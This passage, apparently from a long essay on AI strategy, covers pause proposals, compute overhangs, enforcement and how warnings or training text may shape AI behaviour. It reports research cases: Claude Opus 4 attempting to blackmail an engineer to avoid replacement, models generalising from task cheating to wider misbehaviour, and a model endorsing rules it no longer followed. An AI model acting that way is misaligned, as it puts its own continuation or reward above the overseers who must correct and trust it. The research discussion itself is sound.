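*A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) considers a complete halt but warns that it could backfire. It predicts that any treaty will eventually collapse, as the START nuclear treaties did after thirty years, and argues that a secret project becomes more likely the longer a halt lasts. It favors using the time to study gradually more capable systems. The slowdown would be slow only by the standards of AI, since Rodriguez and Cox describe a world in which the economy still roughly doubles every year.

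### Overhang

An *overhang* is unused capacity, such as chips that pile up during a pause, that allows a sudden jump when development resumes. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples each year, and governments forbid runs larger than the current largest for two years. If chip production continues as before, a lab can increase its largest run sixteenfold as soon as the pause ends. If the pause discourages investment and available compute only doubles each year, the jump is fourfold.

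| Size of the largest training run | Start | After one year | After two years | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4-fold |
| **Pause, compute grows 4-fold a year** | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16-fold |
| **Pause, compute grows 2-fold a year** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |

A sixteenfold jump only takes the lab to where it would have been without a pause, and the pause still gives everyone two years in which nobody trains a bigger model. The jump adds danger because it is sudden. Without the pause, researchers would have had a year to study a model four times the original size before anyone trained one sixteen times the size. In the last row, the jump is no bigger than a normal year's growth, and the lab ends up well behind where it would have been.

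A short pause would probably look more like the second row than the third. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that very large data centres take years to build. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should take four or five years. Many of the data centres that would open during a two-year pause are therefore already under construction. A longer pause would give investors time to cancel projects.

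Governments could also prevent the jump by controlling how development resumes. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a speed limit on yearly gains in capability (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). In the example, a limit of fourfold growth a year would spread the sixteenfold jump over two years. But a speed limit only works while governments enforce it, and the worst overhangs would come after an agreement had collapsed.

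Tom Davidson describes such a collapse in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), the strongest recent version of the overhang argument. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. The fire stands for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Under the plan, governments hold back AI software from about 2030, just before the explosion would start, while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

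By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 5² = 25 times faster than it would have without the agreement. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run 5⁴ = 625 times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040.

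This is worse than the overhang in the table, which only returned the lab to its original path. Without Plan A, the explosion would have started around 2030 on far fewer chips, and people would have had months to notice and respond. Under Plan A, algorithms would accumulate too, because companies would have to publish new techniques even when regulators banned their use. A country that cheated could adopt all the banned techniques at once, which would give each country a reason to cheat before its rival did.

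Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. However, extra chips have a safety benefit, because they let developers get capable AI from big models that reason in readable text. Without them, developers may have to rely on more efficient models whose reasoning people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A.

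Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts much of this. He thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, inspectors can reliably catch cheating, and the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres is reliable.

### Who gets ahead during a pause

A pause could also give the lead to less careful developers, if the careful ones stop alone for longer than their lead lasts. The best Chinese open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, so if only American labs halted for two years, China would take the lead more than a year before the halt ended. A two-month halt would be too short for China to catch up.

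For this reason, a country acting alone should probably keep its pause short. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, starts with a temporary American pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Critics of pauses should also show that whoever took the lead would be less careful. If OpenAI paused alone, for example, Anthropic might benefit more than anyone in China.

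Even if the United States and China stopped together, their relative positions could change. Before the deal in *AI 2040*, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. China would also catch up on algorithms, because every company would publish them. Davidson worries that if the agreement then collapsed, China could win the race and a single dictator could end up ruling the world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship.

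The two governments would also have to accept the terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the parts of the plan most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. If both countries instead halved their compute, the United States would keep its tenfold advantage, and China would see the agreement as a way to hold it back. Any deal has to leave one side partly dissatisfied, which is normal in arms control, but here each side may think the lead in AI decides everything.

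### Safety research without newer models

Belrose expected a pause to cause a "winter" in alignment research. She thought researchers would come to accept plausible but false theories because they would have no new models to test them on.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause wouldn't take away the models that already exist, and Amodei changed his mind about a slowdown partly because researchers can learn much more from them. There is also some doubt about how much newer models would help. Tom Reed reports that a group called Resolution thinks experiments on frontier models can approximate superintelligence only "from below". The group plans to complement such experiments with theory, which researchers could continue during a pause.

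The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more sophisticated version of the objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), mainly about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He thinks progress will be very fast for a few weeks or months, stay fast for about a year and then slow down.

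Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of disaster is 20%, and that a year of research cuts it by a tenth before the system exists but by half in the first year after developers build it. A year's pause now would lower the risk to 18%, while a year's pause just after the system is built would lower it to 10%. In many cases, Bostrom advises building the system quickly and then pausing for a while, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

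A late pause would have to happen when stopping is hardest. A lab with extremely valuable technology, and competitors a few months behind, would be under enormous pressure to use it. If the last stage took weeks, as it might with a large overhang, people might not recognise the right moment until it had passed. A pause now is less useful in Bostrom's model, but it may be easier to carry out. It could also be followed by a later pause, which would be more believable if countries had already practised a treaty under easier conditions.

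Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it immediately gives people more years on average than never building it when:

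(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Once Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, the best choice in his models is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Much of the disagreement is about future generations. Bostrom notes that if they count as well, even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile.

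### Enforcing a pause

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME contains the most notorious proposal for enforcing a pause. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wanted the countries that had signed to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

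Yudkowsky's proposal is less extreme than it sounds, because many laws and treaties ultimately depend on a threat of force, and he was proposing open action by governments. Anyone nearly certain that a data centre will kill everyone on Earth should also prefer almost any war to letting it operate.

Whether the proposal passes Steel's test depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, which is why Manson's complaint about the word matters so much here. The rule "prevent anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe" forbids both the data centre and the airstrike, because a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. If the rule is instead "prevent anything that could plausibly kill everyone", it still forbids the data centre but may allow the airstrike, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war.

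The second version is consistent, but it could justify killing millions of people because of a prediction. As with deterrence by sabotage, the government that strikes may be wrong about what its rival is building. American forces never found the weapons stockpiles that their government had cited as a reason for invading Iraq. Sunstein's *A Concluding Note* (2005) gives that war as a possible example of a precaution that increases danger.

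Plan A tries to make enforcement less dangerous. If American data centres were in Mongolia, China could destroy them without bombing American soil. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running, so China could shut them down without an attack.

Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. The United States doesn't launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, if the United States cheated, China wouldn't destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the American physical economy. China would lose most of its own physical economy in return. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American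 government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying an economy would be far greater.

To fix this, he suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres if they detect cheating, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it has an obvious problem with the means test, since governments that slowed AI down because they couldn't yet trust it would be trusting it to start a war. A simple, well-tested program might deserve that trust even if a superintelligence wouldn't, but a false alarm could still destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it. The fix would also conflict with the agreement Trump and Xi reached in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

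Belrose's fear of tyranny becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model today, and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds every year. A developer would then need about 400 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. Inspectors could watch every building with 100,000 chips without bothering most people, but they would have to search offices and homes to find every pair of chips.

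Governments could slow this process by restricting research. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better AI algorithms. It would leave much less of an overhang than Plan A, but officials would have to police what scientists study and publish. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms and focuses on controlling large clusters. This is much easier to reconcile with a free society, but somebody might publish a method that works on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

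A pause might also last much longer than its supporters intended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett found that some moratoriums ended quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others became permanent bans. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI would be substantially worse than a brief one. Ord, by contrast, prefers a moratorium to a pause because development would resume only after society had decided there was a compelling case for it. This condition makes a moratorium safer if AI remains dangerous, but more harmful if officials never want to give up their power.

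### When fear of backfire goes unquestioned

Some critics make the opposite mistake when they describe how a pause could end in catastrophe and conclude that nobody should pause. They are applying the strong precautionary principle to the pause, and their argument fails Steel's test for the same reason, since carrying on could plausibly end in catastrophe too.

Belrose puts the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a good reason to treat AI differently, but it doesn't show that a pause would help, so both sides still need to argue for their positions.

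Arguments that a pause would raise the risk should at least have to meet the same standard of evidence as arguments for a pause. Hopster observes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility. A critic who expects a pause to lead to world dictatorship should therefore explain how this would happen in as much detail as he demands from people who fear superintelligence. Steel makes a related complaint that analysts who study the side effects of regulation look only for the bad ones. A pause could also have good side effects. For example, companies could use existing models to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone built a model that was better at hacking.

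The acceptable risk of backfire depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. Davidson points out that if extinction is already 99% likely, a faster intelligence explosion can't make things much worse, but if it is only 10% likely, a pause that collapses could do a lot of damage. As a rough illustration, suppose a successful pause halves the risk of disaster, and a pause that collapses reduces the chance of survival by a third.

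| Risk without a pause | Risk if the pause holds | Risk if it collapses | Pause only if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| **50%** | 25% | 67% | 60% |
| **95%** | 47.5% | 97% | 97% |

On these invented figures, someone who puts the risk at 10% should support a pause only if it is very likely to hold, while someone who puts it at 95% should support almost any pause. They could agree completely about overhangs and enforcement and still disagree about whether to pause. Disagreement over a fragile pause therefore doesn't show that the optimist is reckless or that the pessimist is ignoring how it could fail.

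Both of them have reason to want a pause that is less likely to collapse, and some of the preparation requires few resources. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies make verified disclosures of how they allocate their compute. These measures pass Steel's test much more easily than a ban does, because it is hard to see how they could cause a catastrophe. But they may have to come quickly. The AI Futures Project announced on the same day as its proposal that it expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, three years before governments hold back software in its own scenario.

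## Warnings about AI that may bring about what they warn of

The AI Futures Project meant its forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 as a warning. But a company might believe the forecast and hire more engineers for fear of falling behind. Critics say that people who warn about AI have often had this effect and have helped create the danger they describe. These critics are applying the effects test to the act of warning.

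### Predictions that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton described two ways in which a prediction can change the outcome. In a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", he argued that a public prediction can be *self-defeating*, meaning that it stops itself from coming true. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that the masses would grow steadily more miserable. Socialists spread the idea, workers organised partly in response, and collective bargaining slowed the decline Marx had expected.

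*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the reverse, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. In Merton's parable, a false rumour ruins a sound bank. The prophet then cites the result as proof that he was right. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the philosopher Karl Popper later renamed the idea the "Oedipus effect". An oracle warned Laius that his son would kill him, so he abandoned the baby, and Oedipus grew up without knowing who his father was.

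Merton also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to cause the war. A participant in the forum discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggested that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* might be another example. If China wasn't racing to superintelligence in 2024, an American race to beat China would have given it a reason to start.

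Most warnings about AI don't clearly fit Merton's definition, because they may have been true from the start. The bank was sound until the rumour spread, but a superintelligence with bad aims would be dangerous even if nobody had written about one. A true warning can still fail the effects test if it makes the disaster more likely or makes it happen sooner. To find out whether a warning did this, we would have to compare the world with the warning to one without it, and we can observe only one of them.

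### Did the worried start the race?

The philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case that warnings about AI have helped bring about what they warn of in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it. Much of the evidence concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before co-founding DeepMind. After the conference, Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel, another of its co-founders, for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Yudkowsky's blog posts had also persuaded Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, that AGI was dangerous, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind the following year. A decade later, he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised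 $124 million.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, tells a similar story about OpenAI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended a conference on AI safety and signed an open letter about it, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder that took the danger seriously, directed $30 million to OpenAI. From 2015, AI lab leaders could also speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences, where many people worried about AI.

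Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky but was right.

These accounts show that warnings influenced the founders, but not what would have happened without the warnings. Torres thinks there would probably be no AGI race, which is hard to believe. Video game sales funded the development of the chips used to train AI, and the training text came from the internet. Researchers at Google, which didn't depend on Thiel's $1.85 million, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But Google hadn't widely released its own chatbots when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. People worried about AI probably made the race start earlier, perhaps by years, but others would have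 started one eventually.

The comparison with accelerationists is also less damning than it sounds. The e/acc movement is younger than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could not have founded them. And some of Yudkowsky's early influence came from enthusiasm for AI. In 2001 he started a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Legg contributed to it. The Singularity Summit covered the promise of AI as well as the dangers, and Thiel may have funded it because of the promise.

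Still, there is a reason to expect warnings about a powerful technology to misfire. To say that AI could destroy humanity, a speaker has to say that AI could be extremely powerful and that people may be able to build it. A listener can believe all this and decide to build it himself. It doesn't take many such listeners. Suppose a warning convinces 50 very rich people, and each has only a 2% chance of responding by starting a lab. The chance that at least one does is:

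1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The other 49 may be terrified, but their staying out of the business doesn't cancel the new lab.

The people giving the warnings knew about this problem. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's research institute, why raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up AI development. By his account, both agreed that it might make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, says that Landau-Taylor has long been part of the wider community around it, which would make his testimony that of someone close to the movement.

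The warnings may still have done more good than harm, because they also recruited most of the people who now study how to control AI. If they brought powerful AI forward by three years but safety research forward by ten, the world may be better prepared than it would have been without them. Nobody knows either number. The leaders didn't compare the two in 2013, which counts against their judgement but doesn't prove that they chose wrongly.

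Torres compares people worried about AI to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain, and concludes that governments should stop listening to them. A bad record is a fair reason to doubt someone's strategy, but a much weaker reason to doubt their claim that AI is dangerous.

Warnings about AI now do less to attract investment than they may have done in 2010. Almost no investors had heard of AGI then, and one conference could introduce a founder to one of the few who might fund it. The biggest data-centre companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so another essay about how powerful AI could become is unlikely to attract much extra money.

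Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake to happen again with a different audience. He predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. The congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI reasoned this way, although its main worry was China. But companies still build the frontier models, and much of what the government has done since, such as the White House Accord, concerns safety. His prediction could still come true, but it could also defeat itself if campaigners respond to it by asking for inspections and treaties and saying less about how decisive AI will be.

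He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems. A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller harms first, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them.

### Teaching AI to misbehave by writing about it

Warnings about AI can also end up in the data used to train AI models. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including stories about murderous robots and research papers about how an AI might deceive its developers. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that a model trained to predict essays about AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. He asked the labs to test the idea, which he has also called "pretty hypothetical",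 according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out nearly everything about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds, removing roughly 9% of the data. For the other two, they used the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and plot summaries, in which an AI faced a tempting choice. The AI behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

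The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a situation with one good option and one bad one. Some questions covered the same situations as the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Questions that match the documents | Textbook questions |
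|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Documents about AI behaving badly added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Documents about AI behaving well added** | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, while bad examples had a small effect, and only on the questions that matched them. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the version trained with extra bad examples showed little preference either way. The filtered version is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed product news and films along with warnings, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

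Developers then use further training, known as post-training, to turn a model into a useful assistant. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples then chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a model that has read a lot about misbehaviour is easier to train out of it. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

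In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a much more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, then taught both to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the two copies still differed in the expected direction. In more realistic conversations, they behaved about equally well, and no worse than a copy trained on neither set. When the three copies worked as agents, the researchers couldn't tell them apart.

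In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. A year later Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", Euronews (2026) reported. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity at large for its own product.

The research behind the statement is more careful. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of documents about those principles lasted through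 further training.

But the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, so their result doesn't show that the bad stories caused the behavior. Kutasov and colleagues also found that almost all of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, so the model had little to go on except what it had read. Even if the model got the blackmail plot from science fiction, Anthropic had left this gap in its safety training, and later training largely closed it.

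In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how weak the influence of training documents can be. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter. They then showed it 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when they repeated the experiment with 164 of the samples changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter.

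This weakens the hope of making AI safe with uplifting stories. It is also somewhat reassuring for people who write warnings, because bad motives that a model picks up from documents may be as easy to override as good ones. Developers would have to check that the override worked by watching what the model does, since the model that now usually chose the cheaper crew still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

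*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, worries the problem may get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written even more darkly about superhuman AI. The same work describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad prevented this wider misbehaviour. Evidently, what people write about an action can affect what a model infers from having done it.

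People probably don't need to stop publishing warnings, because a single essay is likely to have very little effect on a model. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples and raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. An essay of 5,500 tokens (about 4,000 words) is a millionth of that amount of text. If the effect is proportional, the essay adds at most six millionths of a percentage point, and less in a frontier model, which trains on far more text. Tiny contributions do add up, as with Glover's bandits, and a famous essay inspires thousands of others. But an author can weigh an essay's small contribution against the good it might do for human readers.

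Developers can also choose what their models read, by leaving documents out or adding better ones, which Merton's banker couldn't do for his depositors. One reader of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* thought that people who discuss misaligned AI online should at least try to keep AI companies from scraping their discussions. Another doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. The case for holding back is stronger for technical details. Tice and colleagues note that a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being watched. The danger there comes from the information itself, so it would remain even if fiction portrayed every AI as good.

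The good documents in the experiment often described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. An author who wants to warn people but worries about how the warning might affect AI systems could likewise describe what a trustworthy AI would do in the situation, as well as what a treacherous one might do.

### Campaigns that help the other side

Warnings can also strengthen the people they are aimed at. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful. Futurism suspects AI companies of talking up threats to sell the solutions. Accelerationism, too, was partly a reaction against people who wanted controls.

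One half-serious extension of this argument is that campaigners for a pause and accelerationists should swap tactics. The reasoning is that public opinion decides how strictly governments regulate a technology, and disasters move public opinion more than arguments do. Nuclear power is safer than fossil fuels, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held it back for decades. An accelerationist who thinks long-term should therefore support sensible precautions now, to avoid an accident that frightens the public into a long ban. A campaigner for a pause should think that making today's AI safer won't prevent a later catastrophe, and should let the companies rush so that a frightening accident happens while AI is still too weak to kill everyone.

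The advice to accelerationists is quite good. If they are wrong about how disasters affect regulation, they will have lost a little speed but prevented some accidents. Campaigners who followed the advice meant for them would be risking other people's lives, and nobody would believe their next warning if the plan became public.

It might not work even on its own terms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a survivable disaster comes first and leads to strict rules, which leave a 10% risk of catastrophe. If no such disaster comes, the risk is 40%. The total is:

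0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Now suppose that rushing raises the chance of an early disaster to 60%, but leaves so little time for safety work that the risk without one rises to 60%:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%

On these invented figures, rushing produces more useful disasters and a more dangerous world. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because the three accidents happened at power stations and didn't stop governments from building nuclear weapons. An AI disaster might similarly lead to limits on chatbots but not on military AI, or convince a government that it needed stronger AI than whoever had caused the harm.

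The attack on Hugging Face gives the argument some support, since it was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. But it killed nobody, so campaigners don't need to wish for anything worse. Pilots report near misses, so airlines can learn from those as well as from crashes. Outside evaluators could do the same for AI by publishing what goes wrong inside the labs, without either camp having to pretend to be the other.

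### When people listen

A different problem is that a warning that works can later look like a false alarm. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might treat the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warning had been a hoax.

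Suppose that in 1999 someone thought it equally likely that the bug was serious and that it was trivial, and that repairs had a 95% chance of preventing any serious trouble. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the bug had been serious is:

0.95/(0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

The quiet night should hardly have changed his mind. If nobody had repaired anything, and a serious bug had only a 5% chance of passing unnoticed, the same quiet night would have lowered the figure to:

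0.05/(0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%

We can't judge a warning by whether the disaster happened unless we also know what people did about it. Places that did less about the warning provide better evidence. Italy and Russia prepared much less for the Y2K computer bug than the United States did and had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was, since engineers found and fixed real faults.

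The ozone layer was an easier case. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy it, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. Hardly anyone calls that warning a hoax, because scientists could measure the damage before the treaty took effect and understood the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without it.

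With superintelligence, there may be no measurable evidence like the ozone hole, and no second planet where the warning was ignored, for comparison. People who warn about AI can therefore easily claim that they were right if there is a disaster, and that people listened if there isn't. Optimists have the same temptation to claim success. If the world is still here in 2030, that will not show that Huang's 0% was a better estimate than 5%, and some of the credit may belong to precautions he thought unnecessary.

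In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If the labs slow down and nothing has happened by the following September, his critics will say he was wrong, and he can reply that the slowdown worked. He could make this dispute easier to settle by saying now what evaluators inside the labs should find if he is right. They could test, for example, how far a swarm of the newest agents spreads through a sealed copy of a large network. The result would be evidence for or against his warning even if everyone had followed his advice to slow down.

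## Is self-consistency a good test of a strategic argument?

A critic can check whether an argument is consistent with itself using only the argument, whereas evaluators would need a sealed network and a swarm of agents to test Amodei's warning. The self-consistency test is popular because it is easy to apply, but it may not reveal much about AI because it requires no evidence about AI.

### The case for the test

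Parfit writes that only the charge of self-defeat "needs no assumptions". Many disputes about AI stall because the two sides start from different premises. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away will ignore a calculation that assumes it will arrive in 2030. Katzke and Futerman avoided this problem by granting that superintelligence would be decisive and asking what China would do if it agreed. An advocate of racing can't reply that they underestimate superintelligence. He has to drop an assumption or add one, which makes it clearer what his argument depends on.

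The added assumption is often that the speaker is special. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* traces a principle from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick to R. M. Hare that if something is right for me and wrong for you, our situations must differ in some way besides the fact that I am me. A founder who says his lab should build dangerous AI and a rival's shouldn't therefore has to name the difference. If he says his lab is more careful, others can check whether it is.

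There is also a more surprising argument for the test, which is that people who reason alike may decide alike.

### Do similar people decide alike?

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter describes a game he played with twenty friends in 1983. Without consulting anyone, each friend chose to cooperate or defect, and Hofstadter used that choice in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing.

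Hofstadter thought they should all cooperate. If the problem has one rational answer, everyone who reasons well will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19. He called people *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so. If he was right, "what if everyone in my position did this?" is a realistic question, because the others probably will do the same.

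His friends disappointed him. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and then defected, because his choice couldn't affect anyone else's.

Nagel's objection is also the main one among philosophers. According to *causal decision theory*, people should consider only what their choices cause. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes a woman playing a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin in another room. Under causal decision theory, she should defect, even though the twins will then almost certainly get $1 each when they could have had $5 each.

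*Evidential decision theory* recommends cooperating, because her cooperation is good evidence that her twin will cooperate. But it also gives strange advice. Suppose a gene makes people healthy and also makes them take vitamins, which do nothing for their health. Evidential decision theory could recommend buying the vitamins, since people who take them tend to be healthy. The paper's solution is to count a correlation only when it exists because people use the same decision procedure. Under this rule, the woman should cooperate with her twin but not buy the vitamins.

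Rival labs are much less alike than twins. Let *r* be the chance that another player makes the same choice as me. If I count this correlation, cooperating in Hofstadter's game is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Cooperating is better when:

*r* > 5/7 ≈ 71%

Two of Hofstadter's friends, picked at random, made the same choice only about 56% of the time. Fourny (2017) also notes that Hofstadter defined superrationality for symmetric games, in which the players are in the same position. A country with most of the world's AI compute is not in the same position as a country with a tenth as much.

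The idea may apply better to AI systems than to the companies that build them, since two AI agents can be copies of the same model. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that AI agents that see only a single number measuring how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that can fully inspect each other.

Similarity can also spread distrust. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least this likely to hold back:

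0.1^(1/19) ≈ 89%

A player who notices his own slight doubt may conclude that the others share it, which gives him more reason to doubt them. Hofstadter called this *reverberant doubt*. With five players instead of twenty, each of the others needs to be only about 56% reliable, so a pact among a few frontier labs may be easier to sustain than one among many.

The adoption test doesn't depend on superrationality, though. One lab's choice can cause other labs to make the same choice, as the founding of OpenAI showed, and Nagel would have to count that effect.

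### Self-defeating but true

A book on how to win at poker can't make everyone at the table a winner, but that isn't a mistake in the book, because its advice is meant to help an individual player beat the others.

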